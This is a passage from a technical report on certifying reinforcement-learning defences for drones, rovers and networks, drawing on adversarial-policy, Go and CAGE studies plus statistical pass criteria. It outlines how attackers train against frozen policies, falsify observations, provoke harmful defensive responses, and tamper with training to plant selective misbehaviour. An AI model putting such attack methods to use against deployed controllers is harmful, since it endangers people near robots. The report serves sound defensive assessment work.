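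The numbers do fit if each per-sensor figure is a share of all attacks, including those on the other five sensors. The researchers launched the same number of attacks on each type of sensor, so each received a sixth of the total. A sensor that contributed 3.33 percentage points to the overall rate would then have violations in about 20% of the attacks aimed at it. With 1,200 missions, that means 40 violations in 200 attacks. This is an inference, because the researchers don't give the denominator.

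Attacks on the barometer caused no violations, since SpecGuard can work out altitude from the satellite receiver and the optical-flow sensor instead. The other five sensor types therefore account for all the violations, with an average rate of about 16%. An attacker would choose the weakest sensor, so a certificate should state the violation rate for attacks on each sensor separately.

The barometer result also suggests which combinations to test. An attack on the barometer is harmless while the satellite receiver and the optical-flow sensor still work, but it might not be if the attacker also falsified the satellite signal. The researchers tested a different pair, the satellite receiver and the gyroscope. They consider attacks on several sensors difficult to carry out against a moving vehicle, which is a fair reason to treat them as less likely. But anyone issuing a certificate that left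 out such attacks would have to state the omission in its threat model.

### The two real vehicles

The physical trials used a Tarot 650 drone and an Aion R1 rover. Each completed ten missions under overt attack and ten under stealthy attack without crashing. The missions lasted one to three minutes. The drone's 10% violation rate corresponds to two of its 20 missions, and the rover's 5% rate corresponds to one of 20. Twenty missions per vehicle are too few to establish a precise failure rate.

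In one trial, the rover drove straight beside a long obstacle, and the attack on its gyroscope began after 10 seconds. Without SpecGuard, the rover swung right and hit the obstacle about 5 seconds later, but with SpecGuard it kept almost straight. In the trials, the policy also ran on the vehicles' own small computers, where it added 13.66% to 15.33% to the processor time.

The researchers inserted the false readings in software, between the sensor and the control loop. The motors, wind and ground were real, but nobody transmitted a false satellite signal or played sound at a gyroscope. The trials therefore don't show how real interference would affect the hardware, or whether it would also disturb a sensor the policy uses as a substitute.

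SpecGuard also has a variant that, like ARMOR, controls the drone throughout the flight instead of waiting for an alarm. Its violation rates were 14.8% under overt attacks and 18.66% under stealthy ones, slightly worse than those of the version in the table, and it needed about four times as much training. This variant has no switch between controllers that could fail, but an assessor would have to test its policy throughout ordinary flight.

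### A drone swarm with malware on board

SpecGuard assumes that the vehicle's own software is trustworthy, whereas CAGE Challenge 3 assumed that it was not. The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which teams build software defenders for simulated networks. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges concerned a small enterprise network and the third a network of drones.

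*Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which eighteen drones relay messages for people on the ground after a disaster, all carrying malware installed during manufacture. At each step the malware may activate on a drone, take it over and start to infect its neighbours, flood the network, or block or intercept messages. An agent on each healthy drone can remove intruders, retake an infected drone, or block and unblock traffic. It sees only its own drone and some information about its neighbours.

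An episode lasts up to 500 steps. The defenders lose one point for every message that is blocked or intercepted, or that fails for lack of bandwidth or a route. If the malware takes over the whole swarm, they also lose the points for the remaining steps. Scores range from −9,000 to 0, and the organisers averaged them over 1,000 episodes. Even without malware, the average was −355.3 because some drones were out of range. With malware and no defence, it was −8,292.1, equivalent to losing about 92% of messages.

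Hicks and colleagues trained agents with a standard reinforcement learning method, and these agents scored −7,617.8. A trivial agent that came with the challenge, which always tries to remove intruders from its own drone, did better at −7,396.8. An agent that Hicks and colleagues wrote by hand scored −1,577.7 using a simple protocol in which each healthy drone broadcasts its identity at every step. When a drone falls silent, its neighbours treat it as infected, warn the others and try to retake it.

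A mixed team of seven hand-written agents and 11 learned ones achieved the best result, −1,487.9. The learned agents had first trained among hand-written teammates, with better information about their neighbours and a cleaner reward. In a preliminary ranking from July 2023, the hand-written agent came first among 12 approaches from eight teams, and hand-written agents from several teams scored well above every learned one.

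A manufacturer would need to show that a learned policy outperforms a simple rule in the same trials. An assessor would also have to test the exact team that will fly, since agents that did well beside seven hand-written teammates may do badly without them. A good score in this challenge would not support any claim about flight safety. A separate swarming algorithm moves the drones whatever the agents do, so no decision by a defender can make a drone crash.

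### How a score can mislead

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the next challenge in the series, in which learned agents defend an enterprise network. Its simulator ignores any command sent to an agent that is still busy with an earlier one. If the ignored command was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point, and the published reward tables don't list this penalty. When the auditors switched off the check that one defender, H-MARL Expert, normally uses to see whether an agent is busy, its score fell by 145.98 points per episode. This more than doubled its loss, although the actions the simulator carried out stayed the same.

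Chance also affected the scores. The official evaluation fixes the random numbers that drive the simulated network but not those the policy uses to choose its actions. On the same 100 scenarios, the scores of two identical copies of a policy called KEEP could differ by up to 14.9 points, while 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. An assessor should save every random seed so that someone else can repeat a failed trial exactly.

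A manufacturer that retrains a policy with the same procedure could get a much worse one, so certifying the procedure would not be enough. Each network would need its own trials before anyone installed it. In the audit, the released version of KEEP averaged −191.34. Rice and colleagues trained three new versions with a corrected form of the published procedure, and those versions' average scores ranged from −316.72 to −189.97.

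The losses of both released policies, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, also grew about sixfold when the auditors changed the simulated attacker to concentrate on damage.

### Common mistakes and the tests that would catch them

Problems of this kind are widespread. In *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) checked 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025 for 11 methodological mistakes. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8, counting partial cases. Only four of the papers dealt with cyber-physical systems, the category that includes robots, and the review excluded teams of learning agents like those in CAGE Challenge 3. Its figures therefore describe security research in general, but the same mistakes could distort robot trials.

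The reviewers also ran experiments in a simulated network of 13 machines, where a defender must keep an intruder away from a critical server. The best possible score is 0. They began by changing which side acts first in each step. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained to move second was affected much less, scoring −15.8 in its usual order and −21.0 in the other. On a robot, the equivalent is the delay between the start of an attack, the alarm and the response. A simulator that always lets the policy respond in time could greatly overstate its performance.

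They then changed the attacker. One attacker heads straight for the server, and the other tries to take over the whole network on the way.

| Defender trained against | Score against direct attacker | Score against wandering attacker | Score against a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

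The defender trained against both attackers did better against each one than a defender trained only against the other. But it did worse against each attacker than the defender trained only against that attacker. Against a mix of the two, it did about as well as the defender trained only against the direct attacker, even though that defender did very badly against the wandering one. An average can therefore hide a serious weakness, so a certificate should give a result for each type of attack.

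In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained 20 defenders with each of four groups of settings. Changing a single setting, such as the learning rate, greatly changed the final score. Defenders trained with two of the four groups were still improving when training ended.

The table below lists all 11 mistakes and the share of papers that made each one fully or partly. The test requirements adapt the reviewers' advice to a defensive policy on a robot, and no existing standard contains them in this form.

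| Mistake | Papers | Test requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition of the task | 59% | State everything the policy observes, can do and earns reward for, and how the simulator responds |
| Simulation of the wrong task | 35% | Score collisions and rule violations separately from the reward |
| Hidden information ignored | 61% | Give the policy only data that the robot will have in the field |
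| Training settings not reported | 68% | Keep a full record, so that another team can repeat the training |
| Results from a single training run | 67% | Train at least five policies, report how much they differ, and run the full trials on the one to be installed |
| No sign that training had settled | 71% | Show that performance had stopped changing before training ended |
| No reason given for using learning | 44% | Run the same trials with a simple rule, such as stopping or returning home |
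| Credit given to the wrong component | 50% | Repeat the trials with random actions in place of the policy, and without each supporting component |
| Oversimplified simulation | 41% | Compare simulated runs with recordings from the real robot |
| Assumptions that fail in use | 29% | Break each assumption on purpose, for example with a late alarm or a wrong diagnosis |
| Changes over time ignored | 55% | Test against attackers, places and software versions left out of training |

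The minimum of five training runs comes from the reviewers, who prefer 20 or more. Multiple runs show how reliable the training procedure is, which matters if the manufacturer plans updates. They are weaker evidence of how the network on the robot will perform, so the full trials must use that network.

SpecGuard meets some of these requirements. It publishes its rules and network design, shows how the reward levelled off during training, and tests the policy and the reconstruction separately. However, it doesn't appear to report how much the results vary between training runs, and it doesn't test what happens when the detector is late or the diagnosis identifies the wrong sensor.

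### From single attacks to a set of scenarios

SpecGuard's 500 missions with forced false alarms are a good model for part of the attack-free testing, because they show what the policy does when it takes over without an attack. They don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm in gusty wind or with poor satellite reception, so that rate needs a separate measurement.

Errors in the detector can also change which policy is best. Nyberg and Johnson, in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, trained defenders for a computer network with different rates of missed and false alarms, and compared them with a simple rule that switches on a protection whenever an alarm sounds nearby. The learned defenders handled missed alarms much better than the rule did. False alarms made both perform worse, and when false alarms were very frequent and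 no alarms were missed, the learned defenders had no clear advantage. Because the researchers trained a new defender for each combination of error rates, the results don't show what happens when a detector gets worse after training, for example as a sensor ages.

They also noticed a problem that short trials could miss. Their defender chose its actions partly at random and could not undo them, so over a long enough period it could switch on every protection even if the attacker did nothing. On a robot, such a policy might shut down one healthy component after another during a shift with no attack. Trials without an attack should therefore last at least as long as a real mission, and preferably much longer.

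Network size can also matter. Nyberg and Johnson found that the learned defender did better than the simple rule on the smallest network but worse on the three larger ones. A manufacturer that trained an incident-response policy on a simplified model of a robot, with only a few components, could not assume that the policy would work on the full machine.

Some situations are missing from all these studies. SpecGuard's simulated streets and parks contain trees, benches and lamp posts, but the paper doesn't mention pedestrians. A drone that stays 5 metres from a bench might still land on someone walking past. The published SpecGuard results also don't include attacks on a vehicle that already has a fault, such as a weak motor. A fault leaves the policy with less control over the vehicle, and an attacker might wait for one to occur.

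Communications also need their own trials. CAGE Challenge 3 measures lost messages, but a robot that loses contact with its operator must also decide how to move. If the policy calls for asking a person for help, the assessor should cut the connection and see what the robot does instead.

The following table synthesizes these findings and gaps and is not an existing requirement. The assessor would run each scenario with every response available to the policy and count critical violations in every run. The number of runs depends on how rare a failure the certificate is supposed to exclude.

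| Scenario | What the trial should include | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Full-length missions with wind, vibration and poor satellite reception | False activations per operating hour; mission time lost |
| False alarm | An alarm triggered while every sensor is correct | Critical violations per false alarm; time until normal control returns |
| Each sensor | Sudden and gradual errors, at several sizes and phases of the mission | Violation rate among attacks on that sensor; greatest distance outside the permitted area |
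| Combined sensors | Pairs in which one sensor normally replaces the other | Violation rate for each pair; increase over the worse single attack |
| Compromised component | Malware on a controller or false commands on the internal network | Time to restore the component; safety functions lost meanwhile; unexpected movements |
| Lost communications | A blocked or overloaded link, before and during an attack | Time and distance travelled before the robot reaches a safe state; share of runs in which it never does |
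| Attack during a fault | A weak motor, low battery or failed sensor, followed by an attack | Critical violations compared with the fault alone and the attack alone |
| Unseen environment | Places, weather and obstacles left out of training | Violation rate in each environment; increase over the training environments |
| People nearby | People standing, walking and approaching unexpectedly, including below a drone | Smallest separation; speed and force of any contact; share of runs with a predicted injury |

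## Trials against attackers who adapt to the policy

A policy could pass every scenario in the table above and still fail in use if the assessor chooses the attacks in advance. The manufacturer has to finalize the policy before selling the robot, so an attacker can buy one, study how it responds, and choose an attack that the assessor didn't test.

### Average and worst-case performance

Let *U*(π, *a*) be the probability that a robot running policy π gets through a mission without a critical violation when it faces attacker *a*. An attacker here is a whole strategy, which may depend on what the robot does. Trials with a fixed list measure an average:

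average(π) = Σ *p*(*a*) × *U*(π, *a*), summed over the attackers on the list

where *p*(*a*) is the share of missions flown or driven against attacker *a*. Someone who can choose freely will aim for the minimum:

worst(π) = min *U*(π, *a*), taken over every attacker in the set *A*

The set *A* contains every attacker the threat model allows, so the minimum is undefined until someone writes down the threat model.

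Suppose a policy is tested equally often against each of 100 attackers, and it always survives 99 of them and never survives the other. Its average survival rate is 99% and its minimum is zero. Adding 100 attackers that the policy always survives would raise the average to 99.5% and leave the minimum at zero.

Testers usually cannot calculate the minimum. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) defines the attacker's best response as the strategy that minimises the defender's expected utility, notes that computing it exactly is intractable in a large simulated network, and uses reinforcement learning to approximate it. Finding an attacker *â* this way shows only that worst(π) is at most *U*(π, *â*). A lower bound would require a proof that covers every allowed input.

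Certification also makes the attacker's search easier. Engineers normally validate a safety-critical model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that although the next state depends on both the attacker's action and the robot's, the robot's action now follows a fixed rule, so the attacker can treat that rule as part of the environment and train against it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

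### A procedure for adaptive trials

No standard appears to prescribe a procedure for such trials. The steps below combine practices from several research groups.

1. Freeze the policy. The assessor records the exact network file and the versions of the detector and any state reconstruction, and accepts no changes until the trials end.
2. Set the attacker's knowledge and budget. A black-box attacker sees only what the policy does, a grey-box attacker can run the network on inputs of their choice, and a white-box attacker can read its parameters. The budget limits queries to the policy, training steps and computing time.
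3. Train or search for attackers. Each one earns reward for causing critical violations. The assessor runs several searches with different methods, starting points and random seeds, because any single search can get stuck.
4. Keep the evaluating attackers separate from those used in training. The developers should not see them before the trials end.
5. Report the worst result and the effort behind it. The assessor runs the most successful attacker again in fresh missions, since the worst of many noisy results exaggerates the failure rate, and lists the searches that failed as well.

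*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) defines a precise threat model. The attacker learns only from recordings of the task done safely, sends the policy no extra queries, and may change each observed quantity by at most a fixed amount ε. The same ε is a different size of disturbance for a position in metres than for a rotation rate, so a certificate would need a separate limit for each sensor. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an attacker has grey-box access whenever they can run a copy of the system. An assessor should probably assume at least that much access for a robot on general sale.

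An attacker used in training can be a poor test of the policy. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid movement, an attacker trained in a zero-sum contest with the policy may stop improving, and the policy then overfits to a weak opponent. SpecGuard's attack agent took part in training, so an assessor would need new attackers to evaluate the policy. If a policy fails and the manufacturer retrains it on the attacks that beat it, the assessor has to search for new attacks in the next assessment.

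### Simulated humanoids

Early evidence for trials against adaptive attackers came from games between simulated robots. Gleave and colleagues took policies that another group had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, in which a policy improves by playing versions of its opponent. They then trained new opponents against frozen copies of these policies for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the original training. Training one opponent took about eight hours on four processor cores.

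In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of games. A blocker trained specifically to beat this runner won 86% and never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which observes the blocker's joints, fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a constant, the runner won 99% of games against the same blocker. However, the normal blocker's win rate then rose from 47% to 78%. Removing an input that attackers can manipulate may therefore make a robot worse at ordinary work.

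Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so random disturbances, a common way to test robustness, would have missed the weakness. The method did poorly against four-legged robots, where the opponent controlled fewer of the quantities that the victim observed. This may somewhat reassure a manufacturer whose threat model limits the attacker to one sensor.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the new blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they trained another blocker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner up. The retrained runner could also no longer play well against the normal blocker. Including games against the normal blocker in the retraining largely fixed this, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. An assessor should therefore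 repeat the ordinary trials whenever a manufacturer hardens a policy.

### Go programs and three attempts to harden them

Those humanoids played below human standard, so their weakness might have reflected poor training. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Their first attacker used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then hard-coded a rule against the trick and repeated the attack. The second attacker found an unrelated weakness that KataGo's games against ordinary opponents had not revealed. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones and lets the opponent capture them. This attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it loses to human amateurs.

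*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from known attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues made the other two. They ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and they built a version on a transformer, a different type of neural network. In the table of results, search is the number of positions the program examines per move, and 64 is enough for the standard versions to play at superhuman strength.

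| Version attacked | Search | Attacker | Attacker's training compute, relative to the victim's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | First ring attacker | 10% | 97% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | 512 | New attack without rings | 6% | 91% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attacker | 13% | 65% |
| Trained on known attacks, May 2024 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attacker | 9% | 75% |
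| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Attacker from the last round | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Fresh attacker | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Retrained ring attacker | 467% | 78% |

The nine-round version shows why the attackers used for evaluation must be separate from those used in training. It beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, and a manufacturer could honestly have presented that as a good result. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker without access to the intermediate versions, and it won 81% of games with a twentieth of the computing power. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. An assessor may therefore need more computing power than the developer who patches the policy.

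As in Go, a defensive policy's success against old attackers is probably weak evidence of how it will do against new ones. But win rates in Go are a poor guide to how often a drone would crash, because a defensive policy only has to avoid critical violations, not win, and a sensor attacker may control much less than a Go opponent does.

Some researchers report better results from hardening. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) claims that retraining victims on its attackers made them substantially more resilient to attackers from other algorithms. This would support a certificate only if those other algorithms could train against the retrained victim. Tseng and colleagues suggest having the defender keep updating while attackers probe it. That might work for an online Go program, but a robot that kept updating would no longer be running the policy that was certified.

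### Learned network defenders in 2025 and 2026

Many tests of learned network defenders still use scripted attackers. The second CAGE challenge supplies two: B-Line, which heads for a critical server, and Meander, which takes over each part of the network on the way. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) trained a defender against one and tested it against the other, but did not try a new attacker because designing one is hard. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the paper behind the KEEP defender, made a similar swap and concluded that its approach generalises to new attackers. Two scripts are limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since neither looks for weaknesses in the defender.

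In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers against KEEP and against CardiffUni, the defender that won the challenge. In some versions, they also gave the attacker two new actions, flooding a machine with traffic and a stealthy break-in that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

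The researchers rewarded one group of attackers using the challenge's own scoring, which gives little feedback on progress. They rewarded another group for advancing through a behaviour tree, a diagram of conditions and actions that breaks a goal into stages. They trained each attacker four times, kept the best version and ran it for 1,000 episodes. The figures below are the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server.

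| Defender | New attacker actions | Scripted attackers | Learned, challenge scoring | Learned, behaviour tree | Behaviour-tree attacker after the defender retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | None | 0% | 3% | 66% | – |
| CardiffUni | Flooding | 0% | 4% | 61% | – |
| CardiffUni | Stealth | 0% | 7% | 72% | – |
| CardiffUni | Both | 0% | 24% | 67% | – |
| KEEP | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
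| KEEP | Flooding | 0% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| KEEP | Stealth | 0% | 14% | 71% | 8% |
| KEEP | Both | 0% | 15% | 63% | 0% |

CardiffUni's first row is the most relevant to certification. The attacker had no new actions and the network was unchanged, so learning alone took it from failing every time to disrupting the server two-thirds of the time. KEEP withstood the learning attacker under the same conditions, although its average score fell from −14.9 against B-Line to −42.1.

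Retraining KEEP helped greatly and only slightly reduced its performance against the scripted attackers. However, Potteiger and colleagues retested it on attackers it had just trained with. The hardened runner and the hardened KataGo also looked good at this stage. Someone would need to train a fresh attacker against the new KEEP to find out whether it is hard to beat.

*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in another simulated network, modelled on data from an emulated one. With noisy alarms, one learned defender incurred lower costs than a simple rule, but the learned defenders did significantly worse when the attacker was also learned. Training against more varied attackers may reduce the problem. *PoolFlip* (2025) adds new attackers to a pool during training and reports that its defenders responded successfully to an extended set of evolving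 attackers.

None of these network studies involves a robot, but in *A Secure Robot Learning Framework for Cyber Attack Scheduling and Countermeasure*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to decide when to feed false data to a car-like robot under a limit on the attack's energy. They then trained a controller to recover. They ran experiments in simulation and in the real world, so adaptive trials on actual vehicles seem feasible.

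### False observations

An adaptive attacker can target the policy's observations, the alarm that triggers the policy, or the process that produced it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes altered observations as one of the most studied forms of attack. It also notes that inputs designed to fool one network can fool others with a different design. An attacker might therefore develop an attack on a substitute policy without querying the certified one, and an assessor who allows the attacker only a few queries should take this into account.

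An attacker may be able to make a policy fail without altering any data. The runner observed the fallen blocker accurately, but the situation was strange. Someone near a robot could likewise stand, move or place objects so that correct sensor readings lead the policy to a bad decision. If the threat model covers people nearby, the trials should include attackers who can only change the robot's physical surroundings.

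### Provoked defensive actions

An attacker can try to avoid triggering the detector, as in the stealthy break-in against KEEP, or try to trigger it so that the defence's response causes the damage.

A simulated game shows why the second option can be worthwhile. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) models an attacker and a defender competing for control of ten servers. The defender can restore a server at any time, which removes the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven steps. In one version of the game, the attacker's reward depends on how many servers are either offline or under its control, so an unnecessary restoration benefits it as much as a successful break-in. The attacker can provoke such restorations merely by probing servers, and each probe reduces its reward only slightly.

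For a robot, the provoked action might be an emergency landing, a hard stop or the isolation of a healthy component. An attacker trained to maximise reward will seek such cases only if it is rewarded for them. In the challenge's scoring, the defender pays a penalty for each restoration, but Potteiger and colleagues left that penalty out of the attacker's reward, so their attackers gained nothing directly by provoking a restoration. A robot assessor should count every critical violation as a success for the attacker, whether the false data or the defender's response caused it. The assessor should then report the two kinds separately, because they need different remedies. A better recovery policy won't help if the main danger is that anyone with a cheap transmitter can make the drone land.

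Some of the responses an attacker provokes will be correct. A drone that lands safely because someone is jamming it has failed its mission but hurt no one. The assessor can accept this if the certificate covers only safety, but should still report how easily an attacker can cause it.

### Tampering with training

An attacker can also compromise a policy during training, before it reaches the assessor, without falsifying any rewards. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can only delay or drop rewards. On two Atari video games, even crude delays were highly effective at ruining the resulting policy. Steering the policy towards particular actions in particular situations was harder, but often possible. Checking that rewards arrived in the right order did not stop the attacks.

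An attacker who tampers with training could produce a policy that misbehaves only in a few chosen situations. Such a policy is more worrying than a ruined one because it could pass ordinary trials, and an outside search for failures might never reach those situations. Testing the finished network is therefore not enough. The assessor could also have a team tamper with a copy of the training system, using the access specified in the threat model, and check whether the developer's controls detect the tampering. If they don't, the assessor can test whether the normal trials catch the resulting policy.

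The assessor might also retrain the policy from the developer's records on a clean machine. A large difference in behaviour between the two policies would warrant an explanation, but it would not prove tampering, because training runs can differ widely without it.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

An attack may fail because the attacker is weak, and the experiments give this explanation a lot of support. With no new actions, the attacker trained on the challenge's scoring disrupted CardiffUni's server 3% of the time. That result alone would have suggested the defender was nearly secure, but a better reward raised the figure to 66%. In the KataGo experiments, the fresh attacker that did so well against the nine-round version at low search won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move, while the attacker from the last round won 59% at the same setting. KEEP's zero in the unchanged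 network could mean that the defender is strong or that nobody has yet found the right search.

The usual argument for stating an attacker's budget is that it makes results comparable. Tseng and colleagues judge a policy by the least computing power needed to train an attacker that beats it in a given share of games. Experiments can only set an upper limit on this quantity, since a method that needs less computing power may exist. Still, if an assessor runs the same searches with the same budget against two policies and finds an attacker that beats only one, the result is useful to a buyer. The same comparison can show whether an update has made a policy easier to beat.

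Stating an attacker's compute as a percentage of the victim's training compute is misleading when the victim took little compute to train, which is why the figure for the transformer's attacker is so high, at 467%. A certificate should give absolute figures, such as queries and processor hours, alongside any ratio. Finding an attack can also take much more effort than using it. Human experts learned to carry out the ring attack on KataGo by hand, and it worked on other Go programs without further training. If one well-funded group finds and publishes an attack on a robot, everyone else gets it with almost no effort, and it may work on every unit of that model.

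So the reply works for comparisons, but a failed search still doesn't prove that a policy is safe. An assessor can learn more from a failed search by first trying the search on a policy with a known weakness. If the search can't find that weakness within the budget, its failure against the new policy means very little. If it can, the assessor could reasonably certify that no attacker of a stated kind, found within a stated budget, caused critical violations above a stated rate. The assessor would need to review that claim whenever someone published a better search method.

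## Pass criteria and the number of trials they require

Once an assessor has chosen the scenarios and found the strongest attackers the budget allows, they need a rule for deciding whether the policy passes. A rule of "no collisions in testing" means little unless it also fixes the number of tests. Each of SpecGuard's two real vehicles completed 20 missions without a collision, but a policy that crashes in one mission out of ten would have about a 12% chance of doing the same.

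### The parts of a pass criterion

A pass criterion needs a quantity to measure, a limit on that quantity, a confidence level, a set of scenarios, and a rule for stopping and retesting. The assessor has to set all of them before the first trial.

A pass criterion can easily measure the wrong quantity. Dash and colleagues, for example, divide the number of observed rule violations by the number their attacks were meant to cause, which may differ from the number of missions. A buyer would more likely want to know the share of attacked missions that go wrong.

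The definition of failure can also decide the result. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) present an acceptance test for buyers who can run a policy but can't inspect it. They ran four policies in each of three simulated tasks, for 10,000 episodes per policy. One policy for a simulated car completed its task every time but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of episodes, so a test of task completion alone would have passed it. They therefore count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or breaks the safety limit. Only two of the 12 policies passed. Separate limits for safety and completion would also have caught the car policy and shown the buyer what was wrong with it.

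In these tasks, unsafe behaviour adds to a running total, and an episode counts as unsafe only if the total exceeds a budget. For one policy in a navigation task, raising the budget from 25 to 100 cut the average upper bound on the failure rate from 47.5% to 3.3%. A budget may suit brief departures from a route, but a certificate should count any episode with a collision as unsafe.

A 95% confidence level for the test procedure means that a policy whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

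### Trials without a failure

Suppose a policy causes a critical violation with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, the assessor sets this probability to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a policy completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the assessor can set an upper bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence. A policy with a failure rate above that bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* trials without a failure. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

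Each of SpecGuard's real vehicles completed 20 missions without a collision, which rules out only collision rates above about 13.9%. The 1,200 simulated missions under overt attack also had no collisions, which rules out rates above about 0.25%. For the roughly 200 attacks on any one type of sensor, the bound rises to about 1.5%.

The same formula gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen limit:

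| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. An assessor with a fixed budget can therefore raise confidence much more easily than tighten the limit.

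All these numbers assume independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. If a team flies all 20 missions on one calm afternoon, the missions may provide no more evidence than ten independent ones, which would raise the bound from 13.9% to 25.9%.

For events that can happen at any moment, such as false activations, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. After *T* hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/*T* per hour. The upper limit for performance level *d* is one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would require running one robot for about 340 years without a dangerous failure, or 1,000 robots for about four months.

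### Trials with some failures

If a few trials fail, the assessor can use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. SpecGuard's real drone broke a rule in two of its 20 missions, which gives an upper bound of about 28% on its violation rate.

GS and colleagues calculate how many trials a buyer needs to show with 90% confidence that a policy's failure rate is at most 5%. The buyer needs 45 trials if the policy never fails, 77 if it fails once, 306 if it fails ten times, and 2,275 if it fails 100 times. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, so a policy that is only slightly better than the limit needs many trials to pass.

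One of their car policies failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes, but it was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, just above the 5% limit. The researchers had tested nine noise settings per policy and could certify each one separately. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 10%, they divided it equally among the nine settings (a Bonferroni correction). Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

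An assessor needs this correction if the manufacturer is allowed to keep the conditions that pass and drop the others. If the policy has to pass in every condition, the correction is unnecessary, because a policy with an unacceptable failure rate in one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that condition.

Bounds on average scores can be much less useful than bounds based on counting failures, because they have to allow for the full range of possible rewards. In the navigation task, that range was very large. One policy earned an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, yet the guaranteed minimum for its true average was about −278.

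### Stopping and retesting

Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the plan requires 2,995 clean trials, but one trial fails. The manufacturer asks to continue to 4,742 trials, since one failure in that many would give the same bound. Allowing the extension raises the chance that a policy exactly at the limit passes from 5% to 7.6%, because it adds a 2.6% chance of passing after one failure in the first run. Either plan would have been valid if the assessor had chosen it in advance.

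Retraining and retesting until a policy passes makes a false pass more likely, because each new version has its own 5% chance of passing by luck. If every version is exactly at the limit, and so should not pass, the chance that at least one passes after *m* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*m*. That is 40% after ten attempts and just over half after 14, though the certificate would still state 95% confidence.

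Retraining usually improves a policy, and an assessor should want this, but a pass on the tenth attempt can't show whether the policy got better or got lucky. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the attempts in advance, with 2.5% for the first attempt and half the previous share for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the first three attempts then require 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 trials without a failure. In simulation, the extra trials are a small burden in return for being allowed to try again.

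Each attempt also needs fresh scenarios. The assessor should count attempts made with other assessors too, or a manufacturer could keep switching assessors until one passes its policy. Private tests during development don't have to count, as long as the developers never see the assessor's scenarios.

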